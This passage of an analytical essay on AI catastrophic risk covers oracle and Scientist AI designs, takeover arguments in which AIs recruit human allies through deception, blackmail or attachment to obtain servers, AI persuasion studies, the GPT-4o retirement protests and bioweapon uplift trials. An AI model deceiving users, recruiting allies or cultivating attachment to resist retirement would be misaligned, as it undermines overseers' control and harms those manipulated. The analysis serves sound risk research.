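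Training on real outcomes can reward a system for answers that change those outcomes. The oracle in the bankruptcy example needed no model of people, because the bank kept scoring its published answers against events that those answers had influenced. If the bank had trained it only on bankruptcies from past years, no answer could have changed the result, and calling a healthy firm "doomed" would not have improved its score. So one can ask of any system whether anyone has scored it on events that its own answers could affect. A developer does this by training a model to give more of the answers that bring users back, or by choosing between two versions of a model based on what users do after reading their answers. The raters who scored WebGPT's answers could have done it by accident if the model had been able to plant its own sources on Wikipedia.

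*Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box* (SilentCal, 2018) proposes designing an oracle to have no motive to affect the world. It starts from a known flaw in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI cannot represent itself as part of the physical world, so it could drop an anvil on its own hardware without predicting that this would stop it from working. This is a serious defect in an agent that acts in the world, but it might be useful in an oracle. An *epiphenomenal* oracle would be certain that nothing it did could affect the world or its own workings. Even if it stumbled on a way to take over other people's computers, and those computers sent back the result of a long calculation, it could not conclude that its own actions had produced the result. Breaking out would therefore look futile, and the oracle would have no reason to try.

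Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this design also covers side channels such as page requests, as SilentCal explained in a reply to a commenter. But he marked the idea "Likely wrong" and named several weaknesses. It can't work for a system that tries things at random and repeats whatever gets results, which rules out much of the training developers use today. It also doesn't protect the answers themselves. The oracle might conclude that the physical world contains another AI that reasons just as it does, and that people read that AI's answers. It would then choose the prediction that is most accurate once people have reacted to the other AI's answer, which in the bankruptcy example is "doomed". SilentCal concluded that safe answers need a separate mechanism, such as Armstrong's.

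None of this applies when the harmful aim is the user's. A poisoner can turn a truthful answer into a plan even if the oracle has no aims. Ideally, an oracle could give advice that helped honest people but not the poisoner. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, begin with a small test of whether this is possible. The model Claude Opus 5.5 declined when they asked for ways to make a coworker unhappy, but it listed the tactics with examples when they wrote that they feared such treatment from a coworker and wanted to be prepared.

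Mattsson and colleagues then studied the problem as a contest between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is the other's loss. An AI with more computing power than either gives both the same advice, because it can't tell them apart. They prove that, for a broad class of such contests, advice that always lets the defender find her best strategy also always lets the attacker find his, because a player who knows the defender's best strategy can work out the attacker's with fairly simple calculations. In a simpler example from the paper, treasure is hidden in one of two places. If both sides guess, each can expect half of it. If only the defender knows the place, she can expect three quarters, but if both know it, each can again expect half.

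The result doesn't rule out useful public advice. Mattsson and colleagues also describe a contest in which telling both sides part of the truth helps the defender as much as possible and the attacker not at all. And most real conflicts are not pure contests. A vaccine maker and a poisoner, for example, want different things from the same chemistry. But the theorem assumes nothing about the AI's aims, so the trade-off would still apply to an oracle with no motives.

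### A predictor without aims

The most developed current attempt to build such an oracle is Scientist AI, proposed by the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio with Cohen and colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It is meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals. One component would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio and colleagues foresee it helping human scientists, checking actions that other AI systems propose, and helping researchers build more capable AI safely. To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, they suggest that it could predict what would happen if it did not exist or had no influence. This resembles the counterfactual oracle and gives the same answer for the firm, "solvent".

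*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 14 July 2026) gave the proposal a mathematical form. Earlier work on oracles mostly tried to contain a superintelligence that already had aims, whereas Bengio and colleagues want to train a predictor that never acquires any. They blame unwanted aims on two features of present training. Language models learn to imitate human text, and probably imitate human drives too. Developers then reward them for answers that people like, which selects answers for their effects.

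The remedy for imitation is to label the training data. A measurement or a proved theorem goes in as a fact, but most text goes in as a record that somebody said something. The paper *AI Safety* (September 2026) discusses this proposal and gives the example of a company's statement that its product is safe. The data would record that the company made the statement on a certain date, and the predictor would separately assess whether the product is safe from all the evidence. A sentence such as "I must not let them switch me off" would be evidence about whoever wrote it, and the predictor would have no reason to repeat it as its own.

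*Consequence-invariant* training avoids rewarding a predictor for the effects of its answers. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and the training may never favour one version of it over another because of what happened, or would happen, after people read its answers. If its forecasts change the world, the results can enter the data for a later predictor, but only as ordinary observations. This rules out the bank's way of scoring its oracle, and also the subtler mistake of training several versions, releasing them and keeping the one that turned out most accurate.

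In the 2026 design, the predictor works out what would happen after each possible announcement, and no longer relies on an imagined world without the predictor. For the firm, it would report that announcing a 10 per cent chance of failure leads to a 10 per cent chance, and that announcing 95 per cent leads to 95 per cent, so either forecast would be accurate once announced. Separate software then has to choose between them by written rules that people can audit, such as taking the forecast with the lower risk of harm. Under that rule, the bank would publish 10 per cent. This improves on the counterfactual oracle because the forecast stays accurate after people have read it, and because somebody must openly choose between the two self-fulfilling forecasts.

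Bengio and colleagues use a simple example to show how their training could prevent hidden steering. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance that it moves up equals whatever the predictor announces, as long as the announcement lies between a quarter and three quarters. Every announcement in that range is self-fulfilling, so training for accuracy alone would let a predictor steer the number towards any value. Consequence-invariance requires the predictor to treat equally likely futures alike, so any pull towards +10 on one side must match an equal pull towards −10 on the other. A predictor that meets this requirement can't steer the number towards +10 from every starting point, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still steer the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

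Their main theorem gives an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm even with a safety filter on its answers. The possible predictors are first grouped, before training, by the size of their errors. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a group. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most *C* × *R*. To use invented figures again, if one predictor in a billion in each group were dangerous and training made them a thousand times more common, the chance would be at most one in a million.

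The hard part is showing that *R* and *C* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would take many false answers that fit together, which hardly ever happens by accident, and that *C* is small because nothing in the training rewards harm. Both arguments are reasonable, but the theorem assumes a limit on *C* rather than deriving one. Someone who suspects that ordinary training on hard problems produces hidden aims as a by-product will expect *C* to be large, and the theorem gives them no reason to change their mind. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a predictor might hold beliefs it can't put into words, and that outside tests could hardly establish whether training was consequence-invariant.

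The paper lists further limits. It sets out what the labelling of data must achieve but provides no finished method for it. Its safety argument does not cover honest mistakes due to too little data, users who craft questions to mislead the predictor, or several predictors that interact. It also excludes the safety of agents built on top of a predictor. That matters because both the 2025 proposal and *AI Safety* would have the predictor check the actions of AI agents, for instance before an agent installs a software patch, and an agent that installs patches has write access. The theorem also leaves out people who deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm. A predictor could meet every requirement in the paper and still give accurate probabilities for which of several routes to a nerve agent would work.

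## People persuaded to act for an AI

People who already want to kill don't need to be persuaded to act on an AI's answer, but most users want help with ordinary things like a letter or a rash. For the use premise to hold for them, something must lead a person who wishes nobody any harm to take a step towards a catastrophe.

### Four ways to move people

A person might act on an AI's output because the advice is good, because the AI has deceived them, threatened them or offered them something, or because they have grown attached to it.

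An AI can get people to act without tricking them, by giving *honest advice*. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, cites an experiment in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. It also cites evidence that people don't follow such advice blindly, since few adopted an AI's moral advice when researchers had the AI justify it badly. Good advice can still lead to bad outcomes, as the accurate bankruptcy forecast did. Years of good advice would probably also make people less inclined to check the next answer.

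*Deception* means getting someone to believe something false, such as that a toxin is a harmless enzyme. A user who can't test the claim can judge it only by the AI's past record.

*Paying or threatening* people is harder for a system that can only answer users, because it has no bank account and can't post a user's secrets online. It can still offer a profitable trading idea or the solution to a problem at work in return for help. It can also make promises or bluff, but its threats are weak because the user can end the conversation.

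*Attachment* moves people who act out of affection for the AI or loyalty to it, whether or not it asks them for anything.

| Way of moving people | Open to a system that can only answer (B and C) | What write access (D) adds |
|---|---|---|
| Honest advice | Yes, to whoever asks | Unrequested advice to people the system picks out |
| Deception | Yes, through false or misleading answers | False accounts, forged messages, fake websites |
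| Payment or threat | Only useful information, promises and bluffs | Money, and threats the system can carry out |
| Attachment | Yes, with people who keep coming back | Messages that start or revive contact |

In B and C, the AI also can't choose whom it talks to. If a plan needs a microbiologist, the AI has to wait until one asks it something, and it can't write to her later if she loses interest. Page requests in C do reach outside servers, but a message in a server log is unlikely to persuade anyone to help.

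### The argument about AIs without bodies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in detail in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs could defeat humanity without having bodies. He considered only whether AIs would win if they turned against people, not why they would do so. He assumed that they could do roughly what a skilled person can do from a computer, but not that they were much cleverer than humans. In his argument, their advantage comes from how many of them there are.

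The numbers come from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky assumed 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations per second for each running copy. The computers used for training could then supply

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

of work, or about 300 million copies working for a year. By his estimate, that is between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers, which might bring their number into the billions.

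People could still switch off the servers, so the AIs would need property safe from shutdown. Karnofsky suggested that they could recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or sincere promises of better treatment later. The allies would rent servers and buy land in their own names, making it hard for the authorities to see what was going on. The AIs could then use this property as a base to recruit more people and develop weapons. He compared them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilization using only the internet.

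Nearly all of this needs write access. Karnofsky's AIs trade on markets, open email accounts to coordinate with one another, sign contracts, wire funds and break into servers. These actions all fall under arrangement D. In arrangement B, a company might still run millions of copies, but they could not message one another or hold money.

Recruiting human allies is the part of Karnofsky's argument that still applies to an AI that can only read the web. A user could make a fortune with a chatbot's trading strategy and spend it on servers for the AI. But he might keep the money unless he already wanted to help, and he couldn't run the AI on the servers, because a chatbot's answers don't contain the model that produced them. His motive would have to come from the conversation, and Karnofsky lists ways an AI could win allies without examining how often they would work.

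The website If Anyone Builds It, quoted earlier for its comparison with crime bosses, is the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Their version of the argument relies more on the AI's intelligence than on numbers. They argue that an AI isn't really trapped on its owner's servers if it can interact with users or the wider internet, so they mean the argument to cover arrangement B as well. The AI could get help by paying people, blackmailing them, tricking them "or even just asking". They suggest that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biological laboratory.

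In some early cases, AI systems have brought people together in the physical world. In one, language models planned a storytelling event and invited guests. In another, a language model inadvertently caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist.

Sending invitations requires write access, as do paying people, carrying out blackmail and hacking into robots, which Yudkowsky and Soares also mention. An AI can trick people or ask for their help without it. The false parade could have happened in arrangement B if a person had posted the model's text online, so it is a fair example of people acting on an AI's mistake. But going to a parade takes only an evening, and people go because they expect to enjoy it. Without write access, both versions of the argument depend on how much an AI can talk its own users into doing.

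### How well AI systems persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, each participant discussed a UK policy by text with a human or an AI, without being told which, and rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships and professional canvassers. The debaters could prepare in advance. They also practised with real participants and competed for £1,000 bonuses.

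In the two experiments with debaters, the AI systems moved attitudes about 14 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did. The debaters' effect was six points smaller. Coaching, which included practice against the AI, still left them four points behind. (These are average movements on the scale. They do not mean that 14 people in a hundred changed sides.)

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. If volume is the main cause, greater intelligence may add less than one would expect, since a smarter system can't make people read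 faster. However, a superintelligent persuader might find methods that these experiments could not reveal.

The results on accuracy are more worrying for anyone relying on users to notice deception. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied. False claims were also associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. The conversations were about public policy, where a false statistic has no immediate consequence for the person who believes it. A user who follows false instructions in a workshop may discover the error sooner.

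In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. The AI had instructions to explain what each donation would achieve. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more, an increase more than three times as large. The share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, so some of the AI's lead came from larger gifts.

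AI systems can also persuade people to sign petitions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI systems asked people in the UK to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

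The petition experiments are also a reason to be cautious about studies that measure only opinions. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and the two effects had no detectable correlation. Supplying information worked well on attitudes but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The AI mostly got sympathetic people to do something they had not got round to doing, which is very different from persuading a decent person to help with a crime.

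All these systems had instructions to persuade. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI that had only been asked to advise. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided beforehand how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. On average, they promised £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 with no advice. The differences were not statistically significant, and each group had only about 140 people, so the experiment could have missed a shift of a few pounds.

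Participants nonetheless rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The AI endorsed what the participant had in mind in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the humans. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, but the amounts it suggested in conversation averaged £36.70. An AI may thus not use people's trust to change their minds. An adviser that mostly agrees with its users could still encourage someone who arrives with a terrible idea, but it is poorly suited to recruiting people for a plan of its own.

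### How long the effects last and how they grow

The effect of a single conversation usually fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect on political attitudes remained after a month. In the later comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

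Changes in moral views may last longer, though the evidence is thin. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot shifted people's moral judgments in the direction its designers had chosen, and the shift was still present two weeks later. But the study had only about 50 participants, and the two-week result only just reached statistical significance.

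A plan that took months would therefore outlast the effect of one conversation. But people who use a chatbot every day have hundreds of conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect. This may be the most important gap in the research for judging the risk of catastrophe.

The 2025 study covered 19 models and 76,977 participants. On its best-fitting line, using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points of persuasion. A millionfold increase would add less than ten points if the line continued that far, which nobody can know. Training aimed at persuasion had a larger effect. One model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the reply it predicted would change the person's mind the most. This raised a small, freely available model from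 about six points to nine, roughly level with a much larger commercial one.

Methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The problem with the bank's oracle arises here by design, because these methods select answers for their effect on the reader.

### The defence of GPT-4o

The best-known case of people acting on behalf of an AI began by accident. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT, until 7 August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and withdrew the older model. Users protested, and within days Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced that paying customers could use GPT-4o again. OpenAI (2026) later said that some of these customers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

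The protest came partly from affection for the model and partly from the ordinary anger of customers who had lost a product they liked. Of 1,482 posts examined in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), about 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model, for example as a companion, and about 13 per cent said that people relied on it for work or other tasks. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, studied 61,846 posts from a longer period and found that users also objected to how OpenAI had made the decision and doubted that the new models were an adequate replacement.

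Yudkowsky and Soares take the episode as a warning. They write that GPT-4o flattered its users by reflex and wasn't trying to raise "an army of loyal supporters", so a clever AI that did try could achieve far more. They are right that a system can win defenders without planning to. GPT-4o did so through ordinary conversation, which a system in arrangement B can also have. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that such attachment is a safety concern because it can lead users to oppose a model's retirement. A company that found a dangerous fault in a popular model might hesitate to withdraw it.

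Later events weaken the warning. In January 2026, when only 0.1 per cent of users were choosing GPT-4o each day, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. The protests resumed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that thousands of messages about the model filled the chat of a live podcast on which Altman was a guest. OpenAI still retired the model on the planned date. Its supporters had delayed the retirement by about six months, but only for as long as OpenAI was willing.

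A few users went further and tried to train a replacement on their own computers, using GPT-4o's output. This is the closest the episode comes to Karnofsky's allies with rented servers. The users acted voluntarily, but without the original model they could make only an imitation. They also thought they were saving a friend or a useful tool, and nothing in the episode suggests that they would have hurt anyone to do it.

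### From a petition to mass killing

Helping to kill millions of people would demand far more of someone than signing a petition or giving away a £1 bonus. It would mean risking prison or death and, for most people, overriding their strongest moral conviction. None of the experiments tested anything like this, for ethical reasons. People have helped with mass killing throughout history, but usually as members of armies, police forces or movements whose other members were doing the same. Someone using a chatbot alone has no such group around them and can ask a friend about what the chatbot is telling them to do.

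A large plan also needs several people, and any of them could make it fail. Suppose a plan needs five knowing helpers, and each has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five agree is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Even then, each may confide in somebody or have second thoughts over the following months. If each has a 20 per cent chance of giving the plan away, the chance that it stays secret is about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These figures are invented, and 10 per cent is surely far too high for agreeing to help with mass murder.

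One reply is that helpers don't have to know what their work is for. A laboratory technician may make a substance that she believes is for a vaccine, and a courier may deliver it without opening the box. Their ignorance removes the moral obstacle almost entirely and gives them little to reflect on. If each of five people is 90 per cent likely to do an innocent-looking job, the chance that all five do it is about 59 per cent. The false parade shows that people can act together on false information from a machine, and the persuasion experiments suggest that many would not notice the false claims.

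But hiding the purpose makes the work harder to arrange. Somebody has to order the substance, hire the courier and put the pieces together. In arrangement D, the AI could do this itself by email. In B and C, it would have to persuade a user to organise the work, and that user would see much more of the plan than the technician or the courier. Or the AI could wait for a user who already had a suitable project and corrupt that project, for instance by changing one step in a protocol that a vaccine researcher had asked it to check. That needs no recruitment, but the researcher must have the right equipment and follow the step as written, and her colleagues must miss the change when they test the product.

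Another reply is that one system may talk with hundreds of millions of people. If 300 million people used it and only one in a million could be talked into something monstrous, that would still be 300 people. But the AI would have to find them. If it made its proposal to one user in a thousand, 300,000 people would hear it, and if one in a hundred of those reported it, the company would receive 3,000 complaints. The company can also keep a record of every conversation.

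A careful system could make the proposal only to users who already seemed receptive, which would provoke far fewer complaints. It would still struggle to bring those users together. The 300 might live in 80 countries, and in B and C the AI can't introduce them to each other unless they carry the messages themselves. Copies of the same model might independently arrive at the same plan and give each user a matching part, but it would be fragile if it depended on strangers following separate instructions without contact. Reaching many users helps most if one person is enough, or if many people each do a harmless thing whose effects add up.

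One person may be enough if that person already commands others. An AI that advised a head of government would not have to recruit anyone, because the leader would already have an army. Good advice could earn the leader's trust over several years, and a single false or self-fulfilling forecast in a crisis might then be enough to start a war. The experiments provide little evidence about this case, because their participants were paid volunteers talking about policies they had no power over, whereas a leader has ministers, generals and intelligence services who can object. Those advisers would probably protect less against the AI's influence if they were consulting the same AI.

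## Dangerous knowledge in the hands of people who want it

When a user already wants to kill a great many people, the AI doesn't need an aim of its own, deception or any way to act on the world directly. The main premise still in doubt is the one about means, and much depends on whether a lack of knowledge was what was stopping him.

Honest answers are the dangerous ones in this case. If the AI gives a would-be poisoner false information, it will probably save his victims.

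### Information hazards and uplift

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A forum post, *Types of information hazards*, describes his subtypes. A *data hazard* is information whose details are dangerous, such as the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* is a general idea that creates a risk even without the details. An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to dangerous information that is already public.

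An AI that has read much of the web can create an attention hazard by pointing an attacker to dangerous information that is already public. If a thousand published papers touch on a subject and three of them matter to him, the AI can help him by identifying those three.

Whether an answer adds to the danger depends on what the person could have done without it. *Uplift* is how much using an AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with using other sources. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, similarly uses the word for information or advice that helps malicious people cause serious harm and that they couldn't have found elsewhere. An AI that recites a page from a library book may create an information hazard, but it gives almost no uplift to someone who has the book.

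Knowledge here includes facts, plans, troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, and an AI helps with some of these more than others. Baking bread is a harmless example. The right oven temperature is a fact, and a search engine supplies facts well enough. A plan fits the facts to one baker's flour, oven and free time, which a book written for everybody can't do. Troubleshooting means working out why yesterday's loaf came out flat. A patient adviser is much better than a book at this, because the baker can describe the loaf and ask questions. *Tacit knowledge* is practical skill that people learn by doing and that is hard to put into words, such as knowing by touch when the dough is ready.

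The easiest way to measure uplift is to have people write plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and listed such a trial only for Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, another also had Claude without its safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the results. A plan that looks right to a grader can still fail in the laboratory, and the person who wrote it may not be able to carry it out.

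### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together model how a biologist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless. Of the participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet without any AI. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models, but no biology instruction, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

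The models gave advice and the participants did all the physical work, so the trial is a fair test of an information-only AI. (The participants were allowed to read online forums but not to post on them, so they had read-only access too.)

Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed it, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6 per cent). The trial clearly found no large benefit from AI on its main measure, but a gap of one person is no evidence that AI made things worse.

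The AI group did better on some other measures. In the core task that most people managed, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

So few people finished the harder tasks that Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At the bottom of that range, AI would have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, and at the top it would have more than doubled it. The model put the probability of any benefit at 85.5 per cent. Because the researchers added this analysis after the trial, it deserves less trust than one planned in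 advance, although other versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates.

Small gains evidently did not multiply across the three core tasks. The same statistical model estimated that success on the three together was only 1.32 times as likely, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If three independent tasks were each 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of 1.42³, or about 2.9.

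The trial makes a very large uplift unlikely for novices using these models in these conditions, but it can't exclude a moderate one. The researchers calculated that it had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The trial also gives reason to be cautious about expert opinion, because specialists and experienced forecasters overestimated both the novices and the help they would get from AI. They had predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would finish.

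The trial was easier than a real attack would be in several ways. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock, and they did not have to hide. Their tasks were separate, and some were simplified. They did not have to combine the tasks into one project or produce anything that could hurt people.

In other respects a real attacker would have an easier time. The participants had 156 hours, in 39 four-hour sessions, and could not study at home, whereas someone determined could practise for years. Many also made limited use of the models, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. The models date from mid-2025, which is a long time ago in this field. Hong and colleagues advise against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case.

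### Skill that words don't carry

Some scholars of biological weapons would have expected the main result. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University argues that expertise and organisation, more than materials or equipment, have been the main obstacles for states and terrorists who wanted these weapons. *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, presents her as a key voice for this view. According to a George Mason University summary (2024), even people who thoroughly understand the civilian uses of biology cannot easily make a weapon, and much of the difficulty lies in how scientists share practices and learn from one another. She doubts that AI removes these obstacles, because new tools create new problems that take expertise to solve.

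Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that delicate laboratory work depends on muscle memory and on the memory of how things should look or feel. People acquire these from a mentor at the bench, and reading the entire internet would not supply them.

The usual historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult with a great deal of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training. It tried several times in the early 1990s to kill people with biological weapons, but nobody is known to have died in those attempts. The cult also made a nerve agent, which it used to attack the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. This was far fewer than the millions of deaths the cult's leader would probably have welcomed.

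The cult's failure is good evidence that money and a few scientists are not enough, but it is one case from thirty years ago. It is also hard to say which kind of knowledge was missing. If the cult's scientists lacked skill with their hands, a chatbot would have done little for them. If they were making mistakes that a competent outsider would have spotted in an afternoon, it might have done a lot. A secretive group can't easily ask an outsider, and this is where an AI adviser differs most from anything the cult had. It will discuss a failed experiment at any hour, and it doesn't wonder aloud to a colleague about the strange people who keep calling. (The company that runs it may keep a record of the conversation, however.)

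The main reply to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is that people learn tacit skills by trying, failing and finding out what went wrong, and an adviser can shorten each round even though it can't do the practising. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* takes a moderate version of this position, saying that the risks from AI might not be transformative but that AI could erode the barrier of tacit knowledge, especially as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised. Others go further. 80,000 Hours, which publishes interviews on global risks, titled part of its conversation with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange "The end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier".

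The trial lends some support to both sides. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which fits the idea that people learn bench skills by watching. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

But the core task that most people managed was one that Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit skill. More than half of the internet group succeeded at it without a teacher. In one of the tasks that most people failed, much of the trouble was with explicit knowledge, because the models often gave wrong technical details and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted their first requests for supplies sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the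 right ones. Better models should make fewer such mistakes. To the extent that these mistakes held the novices back, the 2025 results will understate how much a later model could help them, and tacit knowledge will be a weaker barrier than the low completion rate suggests.

### What Anthropic reports about its newer models

Anthropic's published tests of its 2026 models mostly involve people with more training, working on paper. A model reaches the company's lower threshold, *CB-1*, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The higher threshold, *CB-2*, concerns new weapons. Under the June 2026 definition, a model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the scarce, world-leading specialists the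 team would otherwise have to recruit.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 9 June, covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are two forms of one model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 lacks some of them and goes only to vetted partners. Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, although it acknowledged that it is hard to be fully confident whether any model passes that threshold. This was a decision about precautions. It doesn't show that novices can now make weapons, so it doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues.

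The company concluded that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". These statements are compatible, because a model can substantially speed up a team of experts without being able to replace the best of them.

The strongest evidence for CB-2 capabilities came from a defensive exercise about crops. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. All six teams used Mythos 5, and two of the three non-specialist teams produced better work than every specialist team. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without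 AI.

Anthropic took the result as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but there were only six teams. If specialist knowledge made no difference and the ranking were pure luck, non-specialists would still take the top two places one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). The result is therefore weak evidence that the non-specialists were better. It is stronger evidence that the specialists did not have a large lead, which matters more for Anthropic's threshold. But no group worked without AI, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' lead would have been without it, and the figure for working days is only an estimate.

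The exercises that dealt directly with weapons had mixed results. Experts who probed the model said it greatly helped the speed and breadth of research, and several said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. In a separate trial, five three-person teams each used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. They reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the work, but expert reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. The model tended to propose complicated designs, gave optimistic estimates, and sometimes continued with a plan after identifying a flaw in it. It also stated invented quantities as confidently as real ones. Anthropic had no laboratory results showing whether any of the biological designs would work.

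Anthropic has reached the same verdict on later models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, and shared several of the weaknesses that had counted against CB-2 in that model. The verdicts may not mean exactly the same thing, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons.

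Outsiders have had little chance to check these judgements. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. But it objects that the conclusion may rest on fewer than ten experts, with only three on chemical weapons, and that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. For Anthropic's next model, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names outside testers, including Frontier Design, which had taken part in the crop exercise, and the research organisation METR. That doesn't necessarily mean either of them checked the verdict on weapons.

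### Why experts and novices gain differently

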